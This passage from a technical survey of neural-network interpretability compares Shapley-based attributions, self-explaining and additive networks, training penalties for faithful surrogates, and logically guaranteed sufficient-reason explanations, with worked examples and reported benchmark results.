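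But reporting interactions also requires a rule for dividing them. For the worker's pay, measured from zero, Integrated Hessians gives this table:

| | Hours | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Bonus | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The entries sum to 8, and the rows sum to 5 and 3. Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entries as main effects, but the bonus's diagonal entry is 1.5 even though a bonus without hours pays nothing. The off-diagonal entries add up to only half of the interaction, x1·x2 = 6.

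The Shapley interaction index avoids this here. It measures how much more two features add together than they add separately,

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and averages this over sets S of the other features. For the pay it gives 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6, which leaves 2 for the hours alone and nothing for the bonus alone. As before, the interaction depends on the baseline, and measured from 1 hour and a bonus of 1 it is only 2.

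The main obstacle is the number of interactions. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, and a 100-by-100-pixel photograph has almost 50 million pairs of pixels. Shapley interaction indices, like Shapley values, are NP-hard to compute exactly, so no known method is fast for every model. Integrated Hessians needs only derivatives, but it covers only pairs. It also needs special treatment for ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

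In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) look for interactions of any size with a method called Mahé. They fit a small neural network to the model's outputs near the input and use its weights to find features that feed strongly into the same hidden unit. This requires training one network, whereas exhaustive testing would require a number of models that grows as 2ᵖ for p features. They then add the strongest interactions to a surrogate one at a time, and a user can stop when the fit is good enough. The search for interactions relies on the assumption that each hidden unit in the first layer captures at most one interaction. Tsang and colleagues also warn that in a wide neighborhood the interactions may involve too many features to be informative.

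Stopping early is also necessary for the reader. A complete account of a 20-word sentence would have an entry for each of the 1,048,575 nonempty sets of words. With the baseline output included, it would have one number for every way of deleting words from the sentence, so a reader who could understand it could read a table of the model's outputs instead.

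## The view that the explanation must be built into the network

The methods described so far explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to train a network that is easier to explain.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building the explanation into the model wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life. An explanation extracted afterwards is a second model, and Rudin writes that it "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and readers usually can't tell which cases those are.

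An explanation can match most of a model's predictions and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, and a defendant could wrongly be told that race was the reason. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

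Many people accept such risks because they expect simple models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if the people filling in the survey get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learning algorithm produced these rules, which are about as accurate:

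- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The "must be wrong" argument works best against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A local explanation only has to be right near one input, and OpenBox's coefficients for a ReLU network are exactly right throughout a region. But the size of that region is fixed once the network is trained, so only someone training the network can influence it.

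### How a self-explaining network works

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want to keep most of the power of a deep network while computing its output from a short explanation. They start from the linear model and generalize it in three steps.

First, they have a neural network compute the coefficients from the input, which gives f(x) = Σ θi(x)·xi. As the example of the worker's pay showed, such coefficients explain nothing unless something constrains them.

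Second, they replace the raw features with concepts:

f(x) = Σ θi(x)·hi(x)

The function h is a concept encoder, which turns the input into k numbers that each measure how strongly one concept is present. In a scan of a tumor, the concepts might be features doctors already look at, such as how irregular or elongated the tissue is. For a table with meaningful columns, the encoder can return the input unchanged, so h(x) = x.

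Third, they allow ways of combining the terms other than a plain sum, so that f(x) = g(θ1(x)·h1(x), …, θk(x)·hk(x)). The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values and their coefficients. They call the model self-explaining if it has five properties:

- **P1.** The function g is monotone and additively separable, so the terms don't interact when it combines them.
- **P2.** Raising any term θi(x)·hi(x) never lowers the output.
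- **P3.** Around every input x0, the coefficients change at most in proportion to the concepts: ‖θ(x) − θ(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(x0)‖ for some number L and all x within some distance of x0.
- **P4.** Each concept means something to a person.
- **P5.** There are few concepts.

A plain sum has the first two properties, and the last two depend on the application. P3 is meant to make the coefficients behave like those of a linear model, but it is weak on its own because L can be different at every input and as large as necessary. When h(x) = x, any smooth θ satisfies P3, including both sets of coefficients for the worker's pay. Making the coefficients behave like those of a linear model therefore depends mostly on a penalty during training.

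If no expert can supply the concepts, the network can learn them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train the encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the concept values, which keeps the concepts informative. They also encourage sparsity, so that a few concepts with little overlap describe each input. They show what a concept means by displaying its prototypes, the training examples on which its value is highest. In one network for handwritten digits, a concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. Another network misclassified a photograph of a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

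### The gap between the coefficients and the gradient

In a linear model, the coefficients are the gradient. The penalty pushes a self-explaining network toward the same condition by measuring

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJh(x)‖

Here Jh is the Jacobian of h, the table of rates at which each concept changes with each feature. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times this penalty, so a larger λ puts more weight on the explanation.

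We can work out what the penalty measures when h(x) = x. By the product rule,

∂f/∂xj = θj(x) + Σi xi·∂θi/∂xj

so the gap is

∇f(x) − θ(x) = Jθ(x)ᵀx

where Jθ is the Jacobian of the coefficients. It is the part of the gradient that comes from the coefficients themselves changing, which a reader who treats them as fixed will miss. For the worker's pay, x1 + x1·x2, the gradient at (2, 3) is (4, 2), and the gaps are:

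| Coefficients | Value at (2, 3) | Gap | Gap at (2, 3) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + x2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, x1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, x1) | (1, 2) | (x2, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (1 + x2/2, x1/2) | (2.5, 1) | (x2/2, x1/2) | (1.5, 1) | 1.8 |

For this worker, the penalty is lowest for an equal split of the interaction, higher for giving all the credit to hours, and highest for the second reading. For someone who works 3 hours with a bonus of 2, the order of the last two is reversed.

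None of these gaps is zero, and for this function no choice of coefficients can make the gap zero everywhere. If θ equaled the gradient at every input, then f(x) = θ(x)·x would give f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Along the line from zero through x, it follows that

d/dt [f(tx)/t] = [t·∇f(tx)·x − f(tx)]/t² = 0

so f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t. In other words, doubling every feature must double the output. The lender's unit max(0, x2 − 0.4·x1) behaves this way, as does any ReLU network whose units have no fixed terms. The worker's pay doesn't, since doubling both the hours and the bonus raises it from 8 to 28.

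We can also find the smallest possible gap at (2, 3). The coefficients must reproduce the pay, so θ·x = 8, while ∇f·x = 14. The dot product of the gap ∇f − θ with x is therefore always 6, so the gap's length is at least 6/√13, or about 1.66. Coefficients of about (3.08, 0.62) reach this minimum. They attribute about 6.2 of the pay to hours and 1.8 to the bonus.

For a fixed function, the penalty selects one explanation, but that explanation depends on the units. If we record the time in minutes instead of hours, the contributions with the smallest gap become about 2.0 for time and 6.0 for the bonus, although the job and the pay are the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescale every feature to the same variance for their tables, which makes the result independent of the original units, but that scale is also a convention.

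Once the coefficients are as close as possible to the gradient, training can reduce the gap further only by changing the function. This pushes the network toward functions whose outputs scale more proportionally with their inputs, even if they predict less well.

### Accuracy and the removal test

The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on easy problems. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the self-explaining network classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, though that drop means nearly 50% more mistakes. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par for a regularized model of its size, though much larger networks had already passed 95%.

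They also trained it to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from facts about defendants. Its accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear model for classification. Only a comparison with an unrestricted network would show how much the built-in explanation reduced accuracy. When they varied λ on this dataset and one about breast cancer, they found a trade-off between accuracy and stability, although the penalty often improved accuracy too.

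To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one feature or concept at a time, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and compared these drops with the explanation's scores. Removing a pixel from the input to an ordinary network means replacing it with black or an average color, which may produce an input unlike the training data. In a self-explaining network, one can instead set the coefficient θi to zero and leave the image unchanged, which they consider more reliable.

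It is more reliable as a check that the network uses the numbers it reports, but it can't show much else. When the network adds up its terms, setting θi to zero lowers its score by exactly θi(x)·hi(x). Both explanations of the worker's pay would therefore pass, because each correctly predicts the effect of removing its own terms. With the coefficients (4, 0), removing the two terms lowers the pay by 8 and 0, and with (1, 2) it lowers the pay by 2 and 6. If the worker really lost the bonus, the pay would fall by 6, even though the first explanation gives the bonus a coefficient of 0.

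### What the concepts mean

The penalty constrains the coefficients but does not ensure that the concepts are stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. They then searched for small changes to an image that would move the concept values toward those of another digit without changing the predicted digit. In one case, they changed an image of a 9 so that its concept values were close to those of a 2, and the network still classified it as a 9.

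The attack worked across the test set. An altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an ordinary image's concept values are to those of its nearest neighbor of the same digit.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to change too, but they hardly did. This is perhaps the more troubling result, because an image can have the concepts of a 2 and nearly the same coefficients as before, and still be classified as a 9. The coefficients therefore probably carry much of the information about which digit it is. A separate network computes them from the raw image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave that network more capacity than the concept encoder. The explanation shows that a concept counted for or against a digit, but not why it did so in this image.

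Keeping the coefficients fixed doesn't solve the problem. PrototypeDL, an older network, classifies a digit by its distances to a set of learned prototypes and uses the same coefficients for every input. Zheng and colleagues altered an image of a 2 so that its nearest prototype was a 0, but the network still classified it as a 2. They suggest training the concept encoder on altered images, or requiring its output to change slowly with the input.

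A defender of self-explaining networks can reply that the explanation was unstable but not false, because the network did use the strange concept values. But a person interprets a concept through its prototypes, which show only the images where its value is highest, not what else raises it. The altered 9 had the concept values of a 2 but didn't look like a 2, so someone who interpreted those values by their prototypes would have been misled.

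Learned concepts also bring back the original difficulty, because each one is a nonlinear function of the pixels. The pixels can interact inside the encoder even if the concepts don't interact afterwards. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that giving a network a separate structure for contributions doesn't guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, since values inside the network may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions. Concepts that experts define and measure avoid much of this problem, but for many images and texts nobody has a suitable list of concepts.

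### Leaving out the interactions

Researchers have tried several other ways to build in an explanation. The simplest is to forbid interactions. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a separate small network for each feature and add up the results:

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK)

For classification, a final function turns this sum into a probability. Each small network takes a single number, so a reader can see everything it does by plotting one curve. These curves are the model itself, unlike the distilled curves discussed earlier, which only approximated a network. To explain a prediction, a reader finds the height of each curve at the feature's value. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so its heights are measured from that average.

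The table compares these models with less and more flexible ones. The first two columns show AUC (higher is better), and the last two show errors (lower is better).

| | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
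| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

Compared with an unrestricted network, dropping interactions barely worsened performance on the medical and fraud data, but it raised the error on house prices by 14%. A likely reason is that the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, and an additive model has to apply the same jump to every place on that longitude, however far north or south.

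Additive models are also easy to correct. When the researchers trained one on data about reoffending, its curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. They point out that one can set this curve to zero after training. Leaving race out of the training data would be worse, because the model could then spread the bias over features that correlate with race.

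Adding curves for pairs of features would recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers expect this to make the model harder to read, so they recommend finding a few crucial pairs.

### Training for larger linear regions

Another approach keeps the ordinary ReLU network and enlarges the regions in which it is linear. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, start from a formula for the distance between an input and the nearest edge of its region:

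min |z|/‖∇z‖

The minimum is over all hidden units, and z is a unit's value before its ReLU. For the lender's unit and the applicant with an income of 60 and debts of 30, z is 6 and its gradient is (−0.4, 1), so the distance is 6/1.077, or about 5.6. The coefficients are therefore exact for any change of less than about $5,600, including a $5,000 repayment.

Maximizing this distance directly makes training difficult, so the researchers use a smoother substitute. It penalizes steep gradients and units whose z lies between −1 and 1, where they are close to switching. Computing the gradient of every unit takes a lot of computation for large inputs, so they estimate the penalty from a random subset of the input's dimensions.

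In his slides *Interpretability and functional transparency*, Jaakkola distinguishes two goals. Human interpretability requires features that make sense and reasoning a person can follow. Functional transparency requires guaranteed properties, such as a known region in which the model is linear. Larger linear regions improve functional transparency, but an exact list of coefficients for 100,000 pixels is still hard to read.

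*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) also used a penalty that encourages local linearity, training networks on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The penalty was meant to make the networks resist deliberately altered images, so the paper is evidence that such penalties can work at this scale, but not that they improve explanations.

### Training for a better surrogate

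A developer can also train the network so that a surrogate fits it well. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a cooperative game between the network and simple local models called witnesses. The witnesses match the network as closely as they can around each input, and the network learns to reduce the remaining error. The paper applies this method to molecules and time series.

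ExpO, introduced in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, does something similar for tabular data. It draws random points near each training input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds the linear model's mean squared error to the training loss. Ordinary gradient-based training can then reduce both errors together. With d features, the computation grows at least as fast as d³, so the paper also includes a faster version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

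On the regression datasets, the full version of ExpO reduced the surrogates' errors by at least 25%, and often by more than half, while keeping the model's predictions about as accurate or improving them. These errors were measured on test inputs, so the improvement extends beyond the points used in training. For one house in a dataset of house prices, the version that needs less computation cut the error of LIME's explanation from 1.15 to 0.02. In a user study, participants had to use a model's explanations to change its prediction, and they found this easier with ExpO.

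Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with self-explaining networks on breast cancer data. ExpO was more accurate, at 99% against 92%, but slightly harder to explain. When they strengthened its penalty until the accuracies matched, ExpO became easier to explain. This was only one small dataset, and they explained both networks with LIME and another external method, although a self-explaining network supplies its own explanation.

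The explanation of an ExpO network is still a second model, so Rudin's objection applies to it. But the developer has made the explanation's error small and can measure what remains.

Mesomorphic networks show why a penalty is necessary. For each input, they compute a linear model with an intercept and a coefficient for each feature. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) stated that the design "intrinsically learns" to give neighboring inputs similar linear models. But similar linear models aren't necessarily faithful, as Hammer and colleagues showed with a counterexample in which the coefficients are near zero and almost the whole prediction is in the intercept.

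Hammer and colleagues' remedy is local fidelity regularization, which uses the linear model that the network computes for one input to predict the network's output at artificial points between that input and its neighbors in the data. The penalty is the mean squared error of these predictions. They chose this over a penalty on the gradient because gradients can pick up noise and take a lot of computation to use in training.

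In the earlier example, where the true effects were 0.667 and 0.905, the penalty changed the coefficients from about zero to 0.656 and 0.913. The prediction error rose only slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0118.

An intercept that varies with the input makes such close agreement possible, because the coefficients can then equal the gradient for any smooth function, not only for those that scale with their inputs. For the worker's pay at (2, 3), the network could compute the same linear function as the surrogate described earlier, −6 + 4·x1 + 2·x2, which doesn't divide the pay between hours and the bonus. Hammer and colleagues leave the question of how to divide interactions fairly among the coefficients to future work.

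They also tested the penalty on seven real datasets. The network's average AUC was 0.818 with the penalty and 0.808 without it, while the best tree-based method reached 0.829. The penalized network is competitive, as they say, but plain logistic regression averaged 0.820, so the network had no overall advantage over the simpler model. On the dataset with the most features, the penalty lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.752, apparently because the tuning procedure set it too high.

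These approaches differ widely in the size of the problems on which their developers tested them:

| Approach | What it builds in | Largest inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining networks | Coefficients close to the gradient | Small images (MNIST and CIFAR10) |
| Neural additive models | No interactions | Tables |
| Larger linear regions | A gradient that stays constant nearby | Photographs of 299 by 299 pixels |
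| ExpO, full version | A linear surrogate that fits nearby | Tables with up to 102 features |
| Mesomorphic networks with local fidelity regularization | Coefficients that predict nearby outputs | Tables with up to 1,636 features |

None of these tests involved a large language model, and Ji and colleagues list such models among the directions for future research.

### Whether interpretable models can be good enough

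*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a formal version of Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. According to its theorem, no AI system can operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable to people and completely faithful. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Roughly, a short explanation can't fully specify behavior that takes a long program to specify.

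The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness, whereas Rudin would give up the complicated model. But the theorem limits built-in explanations too. If a task requires a long program, no model simple enough to read in full will do it well. A self-explaining network avoids this limit only because its explanation leaves out how it computed the coefficients and concepts. The theorem also does not cover explanations that are almost completely faithful, which might be good enough for most purposes.

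The disagreement is therefore largely about how complex real tasks are. For tables with meaningful columns, the evidence mostly favors Rudin. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the results, find errors in the data and reprocess it.

Images and biology are harder cases for this view. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many interesting problems have no adequate interpretable model. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can understand how it works. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. One of her proposals is a rule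 against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This rule is compatible with the objection because it would still allow a black box where no interpretable model is as accurate.

The reasons for a prediction aren't always obvious, even in a model that anyone can read. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people find by inspecting interpretable models can be correct but full of unnecessary conditions. In the rules for predicting arrests, for example, a reader going down the list for a 40-year-old with five prior offenses would report that the first rule didn't apply because of age, that the second didn't apply either, and that the third did. But all three rules predict an arrest, so having more than three prior offenses is enough for that prediction, regardless of age or sex. The paper's solution is to compute minimal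 reasons like this one, which an algorithm can do efficiently for decision trees and lists of rules.

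## The view that an explanation must carry a guarantee

The rules for predicting arrests make the same prediction for anyone with five prior offenses, whatever their age or sex. The five offenses are therefore a sufficient reason for the prediction. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the model's output whatever the other features are. Unlike a list of scores, it is a definite claim about the model. One counterexample refutes the claim, and if there is none, a computer can sometimes prove the claim.

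Researchers such as Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Adnan Darwiche and Pablo Barceló have built a field around explanations that carry a guarantee. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that when a model's decisions affect people, its explanations should offer the strongest guarantees of rigor. They point out that the most popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, offer none.

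### Finding a sufficient reason by hand

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1:

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3)

A lender might ask applicants under 30 for a guarantor and everyone else for savings. Then x1 is 1 for applicants under 30, x2 is 1 for those with a guarantor, and x3 is 1 for those with savings.

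An approved applicant is under 30 and has both a guarantor and savings, (1, 1, 1). To find a sufficient reason for the approval, we start with all three features fixed and try to free them one at a time. We can free her age because she gets the loan either way. With her age free, we can't also free the guarantor, because a younger applicant with savings but no guarantor is refused. We can't free the savings either, because an older applicant with a guarantor but no savings is refused. This leaves the guarantor and the savings as a sufficient reason.

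If we had started by freeing the savings, we would have ended with her age and the guarantor. Both sets are minimal: dropping any feature from either would break the guarantee. Many researchers reserve the term "sufficient reason" for minimal sets. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), "abductive explanation" and "PI-explanation" are other names for the same thing.

Suppose a refused applicant is under 30, has no guarantor and has savings, (1, 0, 1). The only minimal sufficient reason for her refusal is her age together with the missing guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva call her savings irrelevant to the decision because they appear in no minimal sufficient reason.

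*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves that two decisions with the same sufficient reason must have the same outcome. So if an applicant's age and lack of a guarantor were sufficient reason to refuse her, she can check whether the lender also refused everyone else of that age without a guarantor.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) uses sufficient reasons to detect bias. If some of a decision's minimal sufficient reasons contain a protected feature and others don't, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier will make a biased decision about someone else. Suppose age is protected. The approved applicant's guarantor and savings would have earned her the loan at any age, so that decision is unbiased. But her other sufficient reason includes her age, so the lender must discriminate against someone. The refused applicant is an example, because she would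 have got the loan if she had been older.

Sufficient reasons also determine what would have changed a decision. The approved applicant would have been refused the loan if she had no guarantor, or if she had been both older and without savings. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set of changes that would reverse the decision, since otherwise those changes could reverse it while the reason still held.

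### Settling for a high probability

Strict reasons can be too long to use. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes an approved loan whose strict reason might need six conditions, covering income, debt, employment, citizenship and two measures of account history. Of all the applicants who meet the income and debt conditions, 98% might also be approved.

A probabilistic sufficient reason is a small set of features that fixes the output with high probability. Its relevance error is the probability that an input with the same values for those features gets a different output. In the three-feature example, if all combinations are equally likely, half of applicants with a guarantor are under 30 and get the loan. Half of the rest have savings and get it too. The guarantor alone therefore explains the decision to approve the applicant with a relevance error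 of ¼. Savings alone have the same error, and age alone has an error of ½.

The relaxation makes the explanation depend on a distribution again. If 90% of applicants were under 30, the guarantor's error would fall from 25% to 5%, even though the lender's rule wouldn't change. A strict sufficient reason doesn't depend on how common each kind of applicant is.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the highest score

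Huang and Marques-Silva compared sufficient reasons with exact Shapley values. They defined the value of a set of features as the average output over all combinations of values for the unknown features. The last column of the table uses a different value function, explained below.

| Applicant | Minimal sufficient reasons | Shapley values (age, guarantor, savings) | Scores based on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
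| (1, 1, 1), approved | Age and guarantor; guarantor and savings | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| (1, 0, 1), refused | Age and guarantor | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The refused applicant's savings get a score of 1/8 even though they are irrelevant, and the approved applicant's age gets zero even though it is part of a sufficient reason.

With four features, the ranking itself can be wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva found two functions in which an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree in which features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient reason at (0, 0, 0, 0). A simple function with the same sufficient reason outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees that output whatever x1 is. Yet the irrelevant feature, x1, has the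 largest Shapley value in magnitude, at about 0.17, compared with about −0.12 for each of the other three.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more examples.

The scores are still correct about averages. Learning that x1 is 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value reflects this. But averages can mislead the person who gets the explanation. The refused applicant would read that her savings counted in her favor, even though this lender never considers the savings of anyone under 30.

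The reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to that function and proposes one based on sufficiency. In a simple version, a set of features has value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so contributions can't be negative or cancel out. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, a property that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires of corrected scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes other value functions and a small change to the SHAP software. It also acknowledges that Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, had already noted how much the scores depend on the choice of value function.

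We think the reply is right and narrows the original criticism. The usual Shapley values don't measure which features a decision needs, but Shapley values with a different value function can. But these new scores always sum to 1, so they no longer divide the output among the features, and they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

Huang and Marques-Silva also ran the SHAP software, which estimates Shapley values, on 3,200 inputs from six datasets. They compared its ranking of the features with the ranking given by the exact Shapley values. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 inputs.

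### Why guarantees are expensive

A model with three binary features has eight possible inputs, so we can check them all. With 100 binary features there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Complexity theory classifies problems by the kind of search they need, and a problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

| Task for a neural network | Hard for | What the class involves |
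|---|---|---|
| Find a counterexample to a proposed sufficient reason | NP | Searching for something that is easy to check once found |
| Decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists | Σ2p | Searching for a set, then ruling out every counterexample to it |
| Decide whether k features fix the output with a given probability | NP^PP | Searching for a set, then counting how many inputs agree |
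| Compute exact Shapley values | #P | Counting all the solutions to a problem |

Koriche and colleagues credit the Σ2p result to Barceló and colleagues (2020) and the NP^PP result to Wäldchen and colleagues (2021). The probabilistic version is easier to read but requires a harder kind of computation, because one counterexample is no longer enough to refute an explanation.

Completeness is enough to show why exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks. The scores sum to the output minus the average output, so computing them exactly also gives the average. If the output is always 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely, the average determines how many inputs produce 1. A network can represent any logical formula, and counting the inputs that satisfy a formula is #P-hard. The result doesn't extend to every model. Huang and Marques-Silva used a fast exact method for decision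 trees and some related logical circuits. But for those circuits, no fast method can compute corrected scores unless P = NP, because those scores would identify the relevant features.

Finding a minimal sufficient reason is easier than finding the smallest one. Freeing features one at a time takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order and may be much larger than necessary. Koriche and colleagues report that even approximating the smallest probabilistic reason is NP-hard for both decision trees and networks.

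None of the results in the table relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. According to Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), the result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard for a class called W[2], which researchers take to mean that no algorithm is fast even when the answer contains only a few features. That conclusion would have followed from the hypothesis, but it now depends on a separate assumption, which nobody has proved or refuted.

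Interactions between features account for much of the computation needed to guarantee an explanation. A neural additive model has no such interactions, so each feature's worst possible effect on the output can be calculated separately. We can then let features vary, starting with those that have the smallest effects, and stop when adding another could reverse the decision. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model grows only linearly with the number of features.

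### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues look for an explanation that is short enough to read and whose error they can bound. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. They also want the explanation to show the size and direction of each feature's contribution, which a set of features doesn't do.

They code every feature as +1 or −1 and scale the output to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of coefficients w, of which at most k are nonzero. It must satisfy the anchoring condition

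w·x = f(x)

so the contributions add up exactly to the model's output at the input. For example, an interest rate of 8% might consist of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history.

Two errors measure how good the explanation is:

- **Relevance error** is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over nearby inputs z for which w·z = w·x. These are the inputs that the explanation can't tell apart from the original. For a classifier, it is the probability that such an input gets a different label.
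- **Fidelity error** is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all nearby inputs z. It measures how well the explanation works as a surrogate.

One explanation for the approved applicant is ½·x2 + ½·x3. It equals 1 only for people with both a guarantor and savings, who always get the loan, so it is a perfect sufficient reason, with a relevance error of zero. But it is an imperfect surrogate, because it equals 0 for people with just one of the two, while the model's output for them is 1 or −1. If all combinations are equally likely, its fidelity error is 1/8.

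Koriche and colleagues prove that minimizing the relevance error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, even with linear explanations. They minimize the fidelity error instead, which they can estimate by sampling. In their neighborhood, each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). This is ½ at σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, and about 0.88 at σ = 2. They then show that

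relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

When w·z = w·x, anchoring makes w·z equal to f(x), so the two errors average the same quantity over those inputs. The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the probability of drawing such an input. That probability is at least the chance that all k features in the explanation keep their values, which is 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k. The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the fidelity error. For k = 3, this factor is 8 at σ = 0 and about 1.46 at σ = 2.

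Koriche and colleagues offer two algorithms. Mixed integer programming (MIP) searches for the best choice of k coefficients and can prove that its choice is optimal, but it may take exponential time. Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) alternates between adjusting the coefficients to reduce the error and replacing them with the nearest anchored list that has at most k nonzero entries.

MIP and IHT were both tested on networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, with ten predictions explained for each dataset, using k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. MIP proved its answer optimal on every dataset with up to 69 binary features but usually reached its two-minute limit on larger ones. IHT took less than 0.15 seconds even with 1,652 features, and its fidelity error was never more than 6% above MIP's.

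LIME kept to five features but violated anchoring in all 160 cases. MAPLE violated it in 84% of cases and often used far more than five features, so Koriche and colleagues did not compare its relevance error. The table shows results for five of the datasets, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, MIP | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, MIP | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
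| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (matching records of places) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

LIME was often the better surrogate because it didn't have to match the model's output at the input, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. More samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

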